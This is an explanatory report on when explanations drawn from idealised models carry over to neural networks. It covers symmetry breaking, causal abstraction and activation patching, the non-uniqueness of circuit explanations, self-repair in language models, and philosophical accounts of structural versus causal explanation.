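# Structural and causal explanation: when explanations from idealised models carry over to neural networks

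## The question and the background it needs

Physicists and theorists of deep learning often explain a complicated system using a simpler one that they can solve. A small example is a pencil balanced on its tip, which the physicist Édouard Brézin uses in *Inference* (2018) to illustrate broken symmetry. The upright pencil is the same in every direction until a random disturbance tips it over. If it falls north, the fact that it fell in some direction is separate from the fact that it fell north.

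The pencil fell because upright balance is unstable, so a slight tilt grows, and gravity acts the same way in every compass direction. This explanation doesn't require knowing which draught or tremor caused the tilt. Explaining why the pencil fell north does require knowing this. A draught came from the south, and if it had come from the north, the pencil would have fallen south. The explanation of the fall is structural, because it derives a pattern from a mathematical feature of the system. The explanation of the direction is causal, because it identifies what produced the outcome and what would have changed it.

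The claim about instability comes from a model that treats the pencil as a thin, rigid rod, 18 centimetres long, standing on a perfect point. Under Newton's laws, a small tilt then grows roughly as cosh(9t), with t in seconds, so a rod released a thousandth of a degree off the vertical leans by about four degrees one second later. A real pencil has a worn tip. If the graphite ends in a flat spot half a millimetre across, the pencil rocks back from any lean smaller than about a sixth of a degree, and it can stand in still air. So the explanation from the ideal rod holds for the real pencil when the disturbance is large enough, but fails for the very smallest ones. When someone explains a magnet or a trained neural network with a model that leaves most of it out, we likewise need to ask whether the explanation carries over to the real system.

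### Explanandum, model, target and transfer

Philosophers call the fact or pattern that an explanation is meant to explain the *explanandum*. It helps to specify it early, because similar descriptions of an event can need different explanations. For example, an argument from symmetry can bear on why a pencil fell but not on why it fell north, because the argument treats all directions alike.

The *target system* is the part of the world that a model represents, here the pencil on the desk. An *idealised model* is a simplified description of the target that contains deliberate falsehoods, such as the perfect point. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models in Science* gives frictionless planes, fully rational agents and markets in perfect equilibrium as standard cases. (In machine learning people also call the trained network itself "the model". To keep the two apart, "model" will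 mean the simplified description and "network" the thing it describes, except in the fixed phrase "language model".)

An explanation *transfers* when what accounts for a phenomenon in the idealised model also accounts for it in the target system. Matching behaviour is not enough. On a sloping desk, the blunt pencil may well topple, as the ideal rod does, but it topples because of the slope, and always downhill, so the explanation does not transfer. Ziming Liu, a physicist by training who now studies neural networks, reports a similar objection to AI research in *When I say "toy models", what do I mean?* (2026). Critics say that a result from a toy model, meaning a drastically simplified one, may not hold in a real network, and that even if it does, "it may work for entirely different reasons".

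### Kinds of idealisation

People introduce falsehoods into models for different purposes, and the purpose affects what would count as a check on them. Michael Weisberg's *Three Kinds of Idealization* (2007) defines idealisation as the intentional introduction of distortion into scientific theories. Rohwer and Rice's *Hypothetical Pattern Idealization and Explanatory Models* (2013) describes Weisberg's three kinds in detail, then argues for adding a fourth.

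*Galilean idealisation* distorts a system to make the calculations manageable. Someone calculating how a puck slides across an ice rink may start by assuming that the ice has no friction. This is justified only by practical limits, so one should put the friction back once better mathematics or a faster computer makes that possible. The name comes from Galileo, who wanted to know how bodies fall without resistance. He had no medium without resistance, so he used the least resistant one he could get.

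*Minimalist idealisation* keeps only the factors that make a difference to what is being explained. If you block the outlet of a bicycle pump and slowly push the handle until the air fills half the space, its pressure roughly doubles. This is an example of Boyle's law, and one way to derive the law assumes that gas molecules never collide. They do collide, but at low pressure the collisions don't change the prediction, so there is no reason to add them back for this purpose. The philosopher Michael Strevens, whom Rohwer and Rice quote, holds that the false assumption is even useful, because it points to a factor that makes no difference.

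In *multiple-models idealisation*, scientists build several models that contradict one another and don't expect a single best one to emerge. In Weisberg's example, the US National Weather Service forecasts the weather with three such models, each inaccurate in its own way, because that gives the most accurate predictions. More generally, a modeller who wants both precision and generality may have to get them from different models.

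Rohwer and Rice take their example of the fourth kind from evolutionary biology. In the Hawk-Dove game, animals contest a resource worth V. Hawks fight until one of them is hurt, suffering harm C, which is greater than V, while doves display and back off if attacked. Neither type can take over, because a lone hawk among doves does very well, and so does a lone dove among hawks. The population settles where the two do equally well, which happens when hawks make up a fraction V/C of it. The model assumes an infinite population, random pairing and asexual reproduction, and Rohwer and Rice deny that it is meant to represent the selection process in any actual species. It shows how selection on individuals *could* produce restraint in combat. They say such a model is explanatory without being an explanation. That category may also fit some toy models of networks, where a researcher has shown how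 a behaviour could arise but not yet that it does arise that way in the network of interest.

Philosophers disagree about how much checking an idealisation needs. The obvious procedure is de-idealisation, which means removing the false assumptions one by one and seeing whether the result still holds. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on models, Robert Batterman and Collin Rice have described distortions that cannot be removed without dismantling the model. Luo and Chua (2026), in *De-Idealizing De-Idealization*, hold that the standard account of de-idealisation is itself too idealised. They argue for a looser account, based on what physicists do in practice, in which the use of a model can be justified without fully reversing every false assumption.

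### Neural networks and how they learn

A neural network is a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers, its *weights*. A tiny one takes a single number x and returns

f(x) = a₁·φ(w₁x) + a₂·φ(w₂x).

The four weights are w₁, w₂, a₁ and a₂. The terms φ(w₁x) and φ(w₂x) are called *hidden neurons* because they sit between input and output. φ is a fixed nonlinear function, and a common choice replaces negative numbers with zero. A hidden neuron's value for a particular input is its *activation*. A large language model has billions of weights and many layers, each feeding the next, but its parts are broadly similar to these.

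Training adjusts the weights to reduce the *loss*, a single number that measures how badly the network does on its examples. The usual method is *gradient descent*. The gradient of the loss lists how steeply the loss would rise if one increased each weight slightly, and the method moves every weight a small step in the opposite direction:

new weights = old weights − η × gradient,

where η is the learning rate, or step size. Then it repeats, often many thousands of times. It helps to picture a landscape in which each location is one setting of all the weights and the height is the loss.

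At a *saddle point* the gradient is zero, but the loss falls in some directions and rises in others. Suppose a network has a single linear hidden neuron, so that it multiplies its input by w and then by a. It is trained to return 1 for the input 1, with the loss ½(aw − 1)². When both weights are zero, the loss is 0.5 and the gradient is zero. Changing both weights to 0.1 lowers the loss to about 0.490, but changing one to 0.1 and the other to −0.1 raises it to about 0.510. Gradient descent that starts exactly at zero stays there. From almost any starting point close to zero, gradient descent with small steps ends up near a = w = 1 or a = w = −1, both of which give the correct output. Which one it reaches depends on the starting point, just as the direction in which the pencil falls depends on the draught.

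For this reason among others, engineers use *random initialisation*, which means drawing the starting weights at random, usually from a bell curve centred on zero. Random weights also prevent a worse problem than a slow start. If two hidden neurons start with the same incoming and outgoing weights, they receive the same gradient and remain copies of each other, so a layer of a thousand such neurons could compute no more than a single neuron could.

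Training produces a network that performs a task, but not a description of how it does so. Interpretability researchers try to find out what a given activation represents, which neurons and layers contribute to a given answer, and what procedure those parts carry out together. These researchers are looking for the network's *mechanism*, meaning the parts and interactions that produce a behaviour. Researchers in the neighbouring field of deep learning theory study why training leads to networks with the properties they have. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) compare interpretability to biology and want their own field, which they call learning mechanics, to play the role of physics.

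### Symmetry

A *symmetry* is a transformation that leaves the relevant description of a system unchanged. Rotating a square by 90 degrees about its centre is a symmetry because the square covers the same region as before. Rotating it by 45 degrees is not, because the corners then stick out where the sides were. A square has eight symmetries in total, made up of four rotations (counting the rotation by zero degrees) and four reflections. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Symmetry and Symmetry Breaking* (2003) traces how mathematicians extended this idea from figures to abstract objects such as equations. In each case, they specify a set of transformations and ask what stays the same.

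A network can have symmetries in this wider sense. Swapping the two hidden neurons in the small network above exchanges w₁ with w₂ and a₁ with a₂. This only reorders the two terms of the sum, so f(x) stays the same for every x, and so does the loss, which depends only on the outputs. The same is true of a layer of any size, provided each neuron keeps its incoming and outgoing weights. Ten hidden neurons can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways, all of which compute the same function. In practice, this means the seventh neuron in one training run has no particular relation to the seventh neuron in another.

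In *Symmetry Breaking*, Castellani and Dardashti recommend asking which entity has the symmetry, which symmetry it is, and what mechanism breaks it. They also distinguish the symmetry of a physical system from the symmetry of the laws that govern it. The upright pencil and the laws of its motion are both unchanged by a turn about the vertical axis. Once the pencil lies pointing north, the laws still have that symmetry but the pencil does not. Physicists call this *symmetry breaking*, which means that a system with symmetric laws settles into a state that lacks the symmetry. The symmetry still relates the possible results, since a turn about the vertical axis takes the pencil from pointing north to pointing east, which was equally possible. In the network, the loss corresponds to the laws. Exchanging two hidden neurons leaves the loss unchanged, but if those neurons have different weights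 in the trained network, the exchange produces a different arrangement of the weights.

### An unusual kind of target

Explanations in physics usually concern systems that are hard to inspect. No one can list the orientation of every atom in a bar magnet or reproduce the exact draught that tipped the pencil. Neural networks are easier to inspect. Simon and colleagues divide a deep learning system into its architecture (the form of the function), data, task and learning rule, and point out that all four are explicit. Researchers with access to the network can record every weight, activation and gradient throughout training. By starting from the same random weights and presenting the examples in the same order, they can also repeat a run, apart from small rounding differences, or they can change one thing and see what follows. For the largest commercial language models, this is possible more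 in principle than in practice, because outsiders often cannot see the weights and a second training run is expensive.

None of this makes the equations solvable. A computer can follow the one-line update rule step by step, but no known formula gives a realistic network's final weights from its starting weights and the data. There may be billions of weights, and they affect one another nonlinearly at every step. The data add another difficulty, because one can look at every training example and still have no simple description of the whole dataset. Simon and colleagues think the obstacle is complexity, not opacity. They expect theorists to overcome it with tools that worked in physics, such as solvable special cases and limits like infinite width, and they add that theorists should state where any such theory stops applying.

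Liu points out that someone who studies networks can simplify the network, the data or both, whereas a physicist can simplify the model of a magnet but not the magnet itself. Researchers can therefore compare a result from a simple network on simple data with the full-sized case in stages. Liu describes a student project that began with odd behaviour in a diffusion model, a type of network that generates images, trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. The student reproduced the behaviour with a small network and two-dimensional data, but could not tell whether the mechanism was the same, and the quantity measured in the toy case did not carry over. Liu advised keeping the large network and cutting the data to ten images, one for each class.

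## Causal explanation and how it is tested in a network

A draught from the south explains why the pencil fell north, because a draught from the north would have sent it south. The philosopher James Woodward built a general account of explanation on comparisons like this in *Making Things Happen* (2003). Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard (2025), in *A Communication-First Account of Explanation*, describe the account's core idea as being that an explanation gives people what they need to answer what-if-things-had-been-different questions. To answer one, you consider an *intervention*, which sets one variable from outside and lets other things change only as a result. Philosophers therefore call the account *interventionist*.

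Good predictors can fail this test. If a man takes birth control pills, one can safely predict that he will not become pregnant. But the pills don't explain this, because he would not have become pregnant without them either.

To make such comparisons exact, researchers use a *structural causal model*, which is a set of variables, each with a function that computes its value. Intervening on a variable means replacing its function with a fixed value and recomputing the other variables. In an example from Harding and colleagues, Alice has a tan if she was in Rome and it was sunny there, or if she went to a tanning salon. If Rome was sunny and Alice never went to the salon, then setting "Alice was in Rome" to false removes the tan, so her trip explains the tan.

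A neural network already has this form. Each activation is a variable, and the weights determine the function that computes it from earlier activations. Someone with access to the network can overwrite an activation partway through a computation and let the remaining layers run, and so carry out interventions that philosophers usually have to imagine.

Woodward's account requires fairly little detail. If you know that flipping a switch turns on a lamp, you can answer a what-if question about the lamp without knowing how it is wired. Peter Machamer, Lindley Darden and Carl Craver wanted explanations to cover the wiring as well. *Thinking about Mechanisms* (2000) describes a mechanism as entities and activities organised so that they produce regular changes from a starting condition to a finishing one. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic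 Interpretability*, illustrate the difference with a metal rod that expands when heated. One can cite the law that heated metals expand, but a mechanistic explanation describes how the atoms vibrate more vigorously and so sit further apart on average.

### What counts as mechanistic interpretability

Interpretability researchers have adopted both accounts. They often look for a *circuit*, a subset of a network's neurons and connections that produces a particular behaviour. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, point out that saying a circuit computes a function, or that an internal feature controls a behaviour, is making a causal claim. Such claims need causal evidence.

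Ayonrinde and Jaburi count an explanation of a network as mechanistic interpretability only if it is model-level, ontic, causal-mechanistic and falsifiable. A *model-level* explanation, in the machine-learning sense of "model", is about the network itself, not the product around it, which may run web searches or call the network many times. An *ontic* explanation refers only to things that exist. A *causal-mechanistic* explanation traces every step from cause to effect, so a correlation, a purpose or a general law is not enough. An explanation is *falsifiable* if some possible observation would count against it.

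The ontic requirement matters for idealised models because an explanation that relies on infinitely wide layers cites something no network has. Such an explanation would fall outside this definition however well it predicted. Ayonrinde and Jaburi exclude an explanation by Vikrant Varma and colleagues (2023) that relies on a hypothesised "efficiency" of circuits. They don't mean the label as praise, though, and they expect some work outside the definition to be useful. Barbiero and colleagues (2026) propose another definition, based on symmetry.

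Ayonrinde and Jaburi also distinguish two ways an explanation can fit a network. It is *behaviourally faithful* if it gives the same outputs as the network, and *explanatorily faithful* to the extent that its intermediate steps match the network's activations at each layer. Explanatory faithfulness is close to what transfer requires, because it rules out explanations that reach the same outputs through different steps. Their example of a successful explanation is the one Neel Nanda and colleagues gave in 2023 for a network that does modular addition.

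### Causal abstraction and the interchange intervention

For any input, researchers can write out every multiplication the network performs. Ayonrinde and Jaburi note that this trace amounts to a formal proof that the network gives the output it does, but it is too long to help anyone understand why. Researchers would rather have a short algorithm, but they then need to check that the network carries it out. *Causal abstraction* is a theory of what it means for a network to carry out an algorithm. Roughly, an algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if interventions on the algorithm have the same effects as the corresponding interventions on the network.

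An introduction from the Stanford AI Lab uses a network that adds three numbers perfectly. The network has one hidden layer with three neurons, L1, L2 and L3. Suppose someone guesses that the network adds the first two numbers to get an intermediate value, S1, keeps the third number separately as w, and then adds S1 and w. Many other procedures give the same totals, so checking the outputs can't show whether the guess is right.

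The test starts with the algorithm. On the input [1, 3, 5], S1 is 4 and the output is 9. On [4, 5, 6], S1 is 9 and the output is 15. If the algorithm runs on [1, 3, 5] again, but with S1 replaced by the 9 from the other input, the output becomes 9 + 5 = 14.

To test whether L3 plays the role of S1, the researcher does the same to the network. They run it on [4, 5, 6], record the activation of L3, and insert that activation while running the network on [1, 3, 5]. This is an *interchange intervention*, which many interpretability researchers call activation patching. An output of 14 is evidence that L3 carries the sum of the first two numbers. If L3 carried only the first number, and the other neurons supplied the rest, the output would be 4 + 3 + 5 = 12. If the output didn't depend on L3, it would stay at 9.

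One pair of inputs is rarely enough. For example, the output would also be 12 if L3 carried the sum of the second and third numbers, since 1 + 5 + 6 = 12. Researchers therefore repeat the test with many pairs and report how often the network's output matches the algorithm's, which they call *interchange intervention accuracy*. A network can give the right answer on every ordinary input and still score badly on this measure.

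Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, give the general definition. In slightly simplified notation, it requires that

τ(run(N with i)) = run(A with ω(i))

for every intervention i in some chosen set. N is the network, A is the algorithm, and "run" means computing all the values. The map τ translates the network's activations into values of the algorithm's variables, and ω translates interventions on the network into interventions on the algorithm. Suppose L3 happens to store twice the sum of the first two numbers, and the output neuron halves it before adding the third. Then τ divides L3 by two. Setting L3 to 18 corresponds to setting S1 to 9, and with a third number of 5 both calculations give 14.

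Trained networks seldom keep one variable in one neuron. One neuron might hold S1 + w and another S1 − w. Neither then holds S1, but half their sum does. Geiger and colleagues therefore let the researcher describe the activations in new coordinates before matching them to the algorithm. In one example they report, a network sees two pairs of objects and has to say whether the pairs are alike, meaning that the objects match in both pairs or differ in both. A natural algorithm checks each pair and then compares the two results. Earlier work failed to find this algorithm in the trained network by looking at sets of neurons, but found it after rotating the coordinates of a hidden layer.

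### When several explanations pass

More than one algorithm can pass these tests on the same network. An adding network could have three hidden neurons, L1, L2 and L3, that copy the three inputs, and an output neuron that adds them up. If L1 and L2 together are treated as S1, the sum of the first two numbers, then inserting their values from the run on [4, 5, 6] into the run on [1, 3, 5] gives 4 + 5 + 5 = 14, as the algorithm predicts. Every other pair of inputs works too. But the algorithm that adds the *last* two numbers first also passes every test if L2 and L3 together are treated as its intermediate sum. The network adds the numbers in neither order, since its output neuron adds all three at once, and the first addition happens only in the map from neurons to S1.

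Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for this problem in trained networks small enough to search thoroughly. Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each that computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two binary inputs is 1. They ran every possible circuit in it as a separate network, and 85 computed XOR perfectly. They then tried to interpret the neurons in each circuit as logic gates, and found an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations per circuit.

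Méloux and colleagues also started from an algorithm and looked for it in the network. One way to compute XOR is to check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Another is to check whether only the first is 1, check whether only the second is 1, and accept either. They tested two such algorithms and found 159 ways of matching them to the network with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, including some for each algorithm.

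These totals include some milder disagreements, because Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible if they propose different algorithms or if they put the same algorithm in different parts of the network. Even so, when they increased the width of the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to about four gates.

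*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves that, under reasonable assumptions, one can map any network to any algorithm if there are no limits on the map. As Geiger and colleagues explain the assumptions, the network must solve the task, be large enough for the algorithm to fit, and lose little information in its layers. Passing the test with a sufficiently elaborate map therefore reveals almost nothing about how the network works. Most researchers allow only linear maps, such as rotations, which keeps the test informative if networks store information linearly. But that is an assumption, and in the adding network, two algorithms pass the test even with a linear map.

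Méloux and colleagues raise the possibility that an explanation need not be unique, and is good enough if it lets people predict and control the network. This is reasonable for someone who only wants to change an output, but less satisfactory for finding out whether the network uses the same mechanism as an idealised model, because two incompatible mechanisms can't both be the answer.

Geiger and colleagues use new inputs to choose between the candidate mappings. If a network has a general procedure for deciding whether a price lies within a range, that procedure should still work when the price is in Turkish lira instead of Canadian dollars. An artificial mapping fitted to the original examples will probably fail on the lira prices. They cite Jing Huang and colleagues (2025), who found that causal variables identified with linear maps helped to predict how language models behave on unfamiliar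 versions of a task. This gives a reason to prefer some mappings to others, though it does not prove that any mapping is unique.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that a network has a unique explanation, which is the computation it carries out over its learned representations. They adapt the "no miracles" argument from the philosophy of science, which holds that the success of our best theories would be a miracle if they weren't at least roughly true. Similarly, it would be an odd coincidence if an explanation correctly predicted the activations at every layer without roughly matching the network's own computation. The XOR results weaken this argument for the usual tests, since thousands of explanations pass them and passing is therefore no coincidence. The argument works better with a stricter test, such as requiring each intermediate sum in the adding network to appear somewhere as an activation.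 Both algorithms fail this test. Méloux and colleagues similarly suggest requiring an explanation to account for all of the network's states and justify whatever it leaves out.

Larger networks may have less of this ambiguity. Méloux and colleagues accept that their networks differ drastically from large language models, but they think anyone who expects the problem to disappear should show why. They did find 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of a larger network that had learned to tell handwritten zeros from ones.

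### Self-repair

If a network's behaviour survives the removal of a part, the part may still have contributed to that behaviour. Tom McGrath and colleagues showed this in *The Hydra Effect* (2023) by testing Chinchilla 7B, a language model with seven billion weights, on questions of fact. They measured how much each layer's output directly contributed to the answer, then how much the answer changed when they *ablated* the layer, replacing its output so that it no longer carried the relevant information.

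The two measurements disagreed. Some layers made a large direct contribution, but ablating them changed the answer only a little, because later layers compensated. This *self-repair* typically restored about 70% of the original output. Dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, encourages the network to develop backups. Chinchilla was trained without dropout, so its backups must have come about in some other way.

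Philosophers of causation already had a version of this problem. Suppose Alice went to sunny Rome and also to the tanning salon. She would still have a tan without the salon, but it seems wrong to conclude that the salon played no part. Harding and colleagues describe how Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl respond by asking whether something makes a difference while certain other variables stay fixed. If the Roman sun is held at "off", the salon makes a difference. In a network, one can remove a layer while holding the later layers at their values from the original run. The later layers then can't compensate, and the removed layer's contribution shows up again.

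The two cases aren't quite alike, because the sun in Rome was shining anyway, whereas the later layers start to compensate only after the ablation. The ordinary ablation correctly shows what happens when the layer is missing and everything else can respond, but it doesn't show what the layer was doing before.

Self-repair also supports a broader objection to causal explanations of networks. Philosophers of mind call a state *multiply realisable* if different physical arrangements can produce it, as pain might arise in both a human and an octopus. If a network can produce a behaviour through several pathways, finding and blocking one of them may not stop the behaviour. On this view, knowing the parts may not give safety researchers the control they hope for.

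The objection is serious for anyone who claims to have found *the* mechanism of a behaviour. It is less serious for a claim about which pathway was active on a given input, and researchers discovered self-repair itself through interventions. Philosophers of mind have often used multiple realisability to argue for higher-level explanations, in which the details of the physical arrangement don't matter. Causal abstraction allows such explanations, since one algorithm can match many arrangements of neurons, but this doesn't tell a researcher how many pathways are left to find.

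Joshi and colleagues conclude from such cases that inserting an activation and seeing the behaviour appear shows that the intervention is sufficient to change the output, not that the component is necessary or that no other component could do the same. They endorse a recommendation by Stefan Heimersheim and Neel Nanda (2024) to test in both directions, by restoring a component in a corrupted run to see whether the behaviour returns and corrupting it in a normal run to see whether the behaviour disappears. Even together, these tests don't rule out other pathways.

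### How far a causal result reaches

Joshi and colleagues sort evidence using Pearl's *causal ladder*, which distinguishes association, intervention and counterfactuals. Their example is a language model that refuses harmful requests.

| Evidence | What it supports | What it does not support |
|---|---|---|
| Activations in a layer predict refusal | One can read refusal off this layer | This layer computes refusal |
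| Changing the activations changes how often the network refuses | Intervening here affects refusal under the tested conditions | This is the only refusal mechanism, or it will work against new attacks |
| For one harmful prompt that the network answered, a particular change would have produced a refusal | The change would have worked on that prompt | It would work on other prompts |

The counterfactual question in the last row is easier to approach in a network than in medicine, because a researcher can rerun the same prompt with one activation changed. But the researcher still has to specify what else stays fixed. After an ablation, the answer can depend on whether the later layers are recomputed or held at their original values.

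Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims in 50 papers to see how well researchers keep to these limits. About half of the claims could be read as stronger than the evidence supported. For instance, a paper might report an intervention and then refer to "the circuit", as if there were only one. The estimate depends on how one reads verbs such as "encodes", which some researchers use loosely. Joshi and colleagues attribute the mismatch to unsettled terminology, not to unreliable findings.

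A causal effect may also fail to carry over to new inputs. Joshi and colleagues cite cases in which researchers edited a fact in a language model and the edit stopped working when someone paraphrased the question. They recommend stating in advance which interventions a claim covers, which explanations cannot be distinguished using the evidence, and under what conditions the result should hold elsewhere. Suppose all the positive reviews in the available text are about films and all the negative ones are about restaurants. An intervention might then appear to change the sentiment when it actually changes the topic. More reviews of the same kind won't help separate the two explanations, but a few negative film reviews might.

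Nanda and colleagues (2025) defend a more pragmatic approach: researchers choose test tasks that resemble their final goal and judge methods by how well they perform. Joshi and colleagues answer that success on a test task is informative only if it rules out explanations that would succeed on that task but fail on the real goal. The positions are closer than they sound, because a sufficiently varied set of test tasks would rule out many of those explanations. The disagreement matters most when the real goal involves situations that nobody can test beforehand.

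The same limits apply when the target is a different network. Suppose interchange interventions show that a small network adds its first two numbers in L3. A second network, trained from different random weights, may give identical totals but add the numbers in another order, so matching behaviour doesn't show that the explanation transfers. The researcher can repeat the interventions on the second network. Otherwise, they would need another reason to think that both networks share the relevant causal structure, because the interventions on the first network don't show this.

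## Structural explanation and how it differs from causal explanation

An argument from symmetry can apply to networks that nobody has intervened on. If a constraint holds for every network of a certain form, a researcher who has checked that a second network has that form doesn't need to repeat every experiment done on the first. But such an argument usually doesn't explain how any particular network arrived at its weights.

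### Senses of "structural"

In this report, a *structural explanation* derives a pattern from a symmetry, constraint or other mathematical feature of a system, without tracing the process that produced the pattern. In "structural causal model", "structural" refers to the model's equations, and the explanations are causal. The philosopher Ernan McMullin's "structural explanations" are also causal, since they describe the parts that cause a feature and how those parts are arranged, as Lange (2013) points out in *What Makes a Scientific Explanation Distinctively Mathematical*. Explaining a network's behaviour by a circuit would be structural in McMullin's sense, but here it counts as mechanistic.

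Social scientists also use the term "structural explanation", in a sense that partly overlaps with the one adopted here. *Understanding Abstracting Structural Explanations* takes an example from Alan Garfinkel, in which a teacher has a rule of giving a class of 50 exactly one A, 24 Bs and 25 Cs. Mary gets the A. Her essay was thoughtful and well researched, but the best B essay may have been too, so a full explanation has to mention the grading rule. The rule alone explains why exactly one student got an A, but explaining why it was Mary also requires comparing her essay with the others.

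In Alisa Bokulich's *structural model explanation*, a model can explain using things that don't exist. A *topological explanation* relies on how a system's parts are connected, or on features of its shape that stay the same when it is stretched or bent.

### Facts that no causal law could make so necessary

A mother can't share 23 strawberries equally among three children without cutting any, however she hands them out, because 23 is not divisible by 3. Lange calls explanations like this *distinctively mathematical*. They explain a fact by showing that it is more necessary than any ordinary causal law could make it.

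Using mathematics is not enough to make an explanation structural. Physicists need an integral to calculate the electric field around a long charged wire, but the explanation is still causal because the charges produce the field.

In 1735 the town of Königsberg had seven bridges joining four areas of land, and nobody could find a walk that crossed each bridge exactly once. Every time a walker passes through an area, they use one bridge to arrive and another to leave. An area with an odd number of bridges must therefore be where the walk starts or ends, so the walk is possible only if at most two areas have an odd number. All four areas in Königsberg had an odd number, so no such walk existed.

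Lange also gives an example that includes some physics, the double pendulum, which is one pendulum hanging from the end of another. It has at least four equilibrium positions, where it would stay put if placed at rest. We can explain them causally by writing down the energy due to gravity and solving for the angles at which its gradient is zero.

The other explanation doesn't need the formula for the energy. Two angles describe each position of the pendulum, and each angle returns to its starting value after a full turn, so the set of all positions has the shape of a doughnut's surface. The energy gives every point on this surface a height. For a smooth landscape on such a surface, the numbers of low points, saddle points and high points satisfy

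lows − saddles + highs = 0.

There must be at least one low point and one high point, so there are at least two saddles and four equilibria in all. The same argument applies if someone adds springs or replaces the bobs with uneven weights. If we calculated the equilibria of two such pendulums separately, it would look like a coincidence that both have at least four.

This argument still relies on Newton's second law, which connects equilibrium with zero force. Lange replies that the second law describes a framework for all possible forces and would still have held if gravity had been different, so he treats it as more necessary than the law of gravity. The counting rule also assumes that every stationary point is an ordinary low point, high point or saddle. This assumption fails for the function sin x + sin y + sin(x + y), which has only three stationary points on the doughnut because two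 saddles have merged into one.

By Lange's standard, the explanation of why the balanced pencil falls is causal, since it relies on gravity. It is also structural in the sense used here, so an explanation can be both structural and causal.

### Dependence without intervention

French and Saatsi (2018), in *Symmetries and Explanatory Dependencies in Physics*, start from Woodward's what-if questions but drop the requirement that an intervention could bring about the imagined change. On their account, a symmetry explains a fact if that fact would have been different without the symmetry.

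One of their examples is a dying star. After a star like the sun runs out of fuel, it collapses under its own gravity, but the collapse stops when the star is about the size of the Earth. Physicists explain this with Pauli's exclusion principle, which says that no two electrons can be in the same state. The principle follows from a symmetry requirement on electrons: exchanging two of them must change only the sign of their joint quantum state. As the star shrinks, the low-energy states fill up and the remaining electrons have to occupy higher-energy ones, which resists further collapse. Without the exclusion principle, the collapse wouldn't stop there.

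Nobody could suspend the principle in one star while it still held elsewhere. It limits which states are possible, so French and Saatsi doubt that the idea of an intervention applies to it. They still think that physics determines what would happen without the principle.

Bradford Skow defends a causal reading of the same case. He treats pressure as a disposition to expand into another body's space, whatever its source, and says that the electrons' outward pressure balances gravity. French and Saatsi question whether pressure in this abstract sense is a cause, but they rely mainly on other examples, such as table salt. The energy needed to separate the sodium and chlorine in salt includes a contribution from the exclusion principle, and this contribution doesn't correspond to any of the four known forces.

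### Abstract causal explanations

Some philosophers think that apparently non-causal explanations are causal explanations with most of the detail removed. Suppose boiling water cracks a glass flask. One particular molecule started the crack, but if it hadn't, another would have, so the temperature is a better explanation than the molecule. *Understanding Abstracting Structural Explanations* fits cases like this into Woodward's account by treating them as a switch to more abstract variables. One can still change the temperature to see what happens to the flask.

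Lange agrees that leaving out detail doesn't make an explanation non-causal. Explaining that a square peg won't go into a round hole because of their shapes leaves out the forces between molecules, but the explanation is still causal. He bases the distinction between causal and non-causal explanation on necessity instead.

The Königsberg case shows how close the positions are. A defender of the causal view can point out that the town could have changed the layout. Removing any one of the seven bridges would have left exactly two areas with an odd number of bridges, and the walk would have been possible. So whether the walk is possible does depend on something people could change, although no one can change the theorem that connects the layout to the walk.

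Craver and Povich (2017) conclude in *The Directionality of Distinctively Mathematical Explanations* that a single explanation usually combines natural facts and mathematical necessities, rather than the two belonging to opposing kinds of explanation. This seems right for neural networks too. Knowing which parts of an explanation come from a proof and which need an experiment matters more than whether we call the explanation structural or causal.

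### The flagpole and its shadow

A good account of explanation should correctly identify which of two facts explains the other. *Inference, Explanation, and Asymmetry* (Khalifa, Millson and Risjord, 2018) gives figures for an example by Sylvain Bromberger, which is usually retold with a flagpole. The Empire State Building is 1,454 feet tall. When the sun is 60 degrees above the horizon, the building's shadow is 1,454 / tan 60° ≈ 839.5 feet long. One can also calculate the height from the shadow, but the shadow doesn't explain the height.

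The simple answer on causal accounts is that the building causes the shadow and not the reverse. Adding a floor would make the shadow longer, but the building's height would not change if the shadow lengthened because the sun sank.

Jansson (2014), in *Causal Theories of Explanation and the Challenge of Explanatory Disagreement*, argues that relying on causes to give the direction of explanation raises another problem. Newton said he had explained the motions of the planets and the tides by gravity, but also that he hadn't found the cause of gravity. If only causes explain, it is hard to see how both claims could be reasonable. A defender of Woodward could say that Newton did have a cause in the relevant sense, since changing one body's mass would change another's motion. But Jansson argues that people at the time doubted whether gravity could be a cause at all, and that Newton claimed to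 have an explanation without first settling that question.

Structural explanations can't simply use the direction of causation, and most mathematical relations have no direction of their own. Craver and Povich use this against Lange by reversing his examples. Suppose the mother did share her strawberries equally among her three children. Since 23 isn't divisible by 3, it follows that she didn't have 23 strawberries. The argument uses the same fact about division, but it doesn't explain why she didn't have 23.

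*Modality and constitution in distinctively mathematical explanations* (Povich, 2020) reports Lange's reply that a legitimate explanation relies on a fact that people understand to be part of the task in question. Having 23 strawberries is part of the task of sharing them, but sharing them equally is not part of the task of having some number of strawberries. However, one can word the question so that it includes the wrong fact. If someone asks why a mother who shared her strawberries equally among three children didn't have 23, the equal sharing is part of the question but still doesn't explain the number.

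Khalifa and colleagues look for the direction of explanation in the inference itself. For example, at any moment, at least one pair of opposite points on the equator has the same temperature. The difference between the temperature at a point and the temperature at its opposite has the reverse sign halfway around the equator, so if temperature varies continuously, the difference must be zero somewhere. The argument doesn't work the other way round, because a matching pair doesn't imply that temperature is continuous. This rules out simply swapping premise and conclusion, but not a reversal like the one about strawberries. If no opposite points matched, it would follow that the temperature jumped somewhere, but the lack of a match wouldn't explain the jump.

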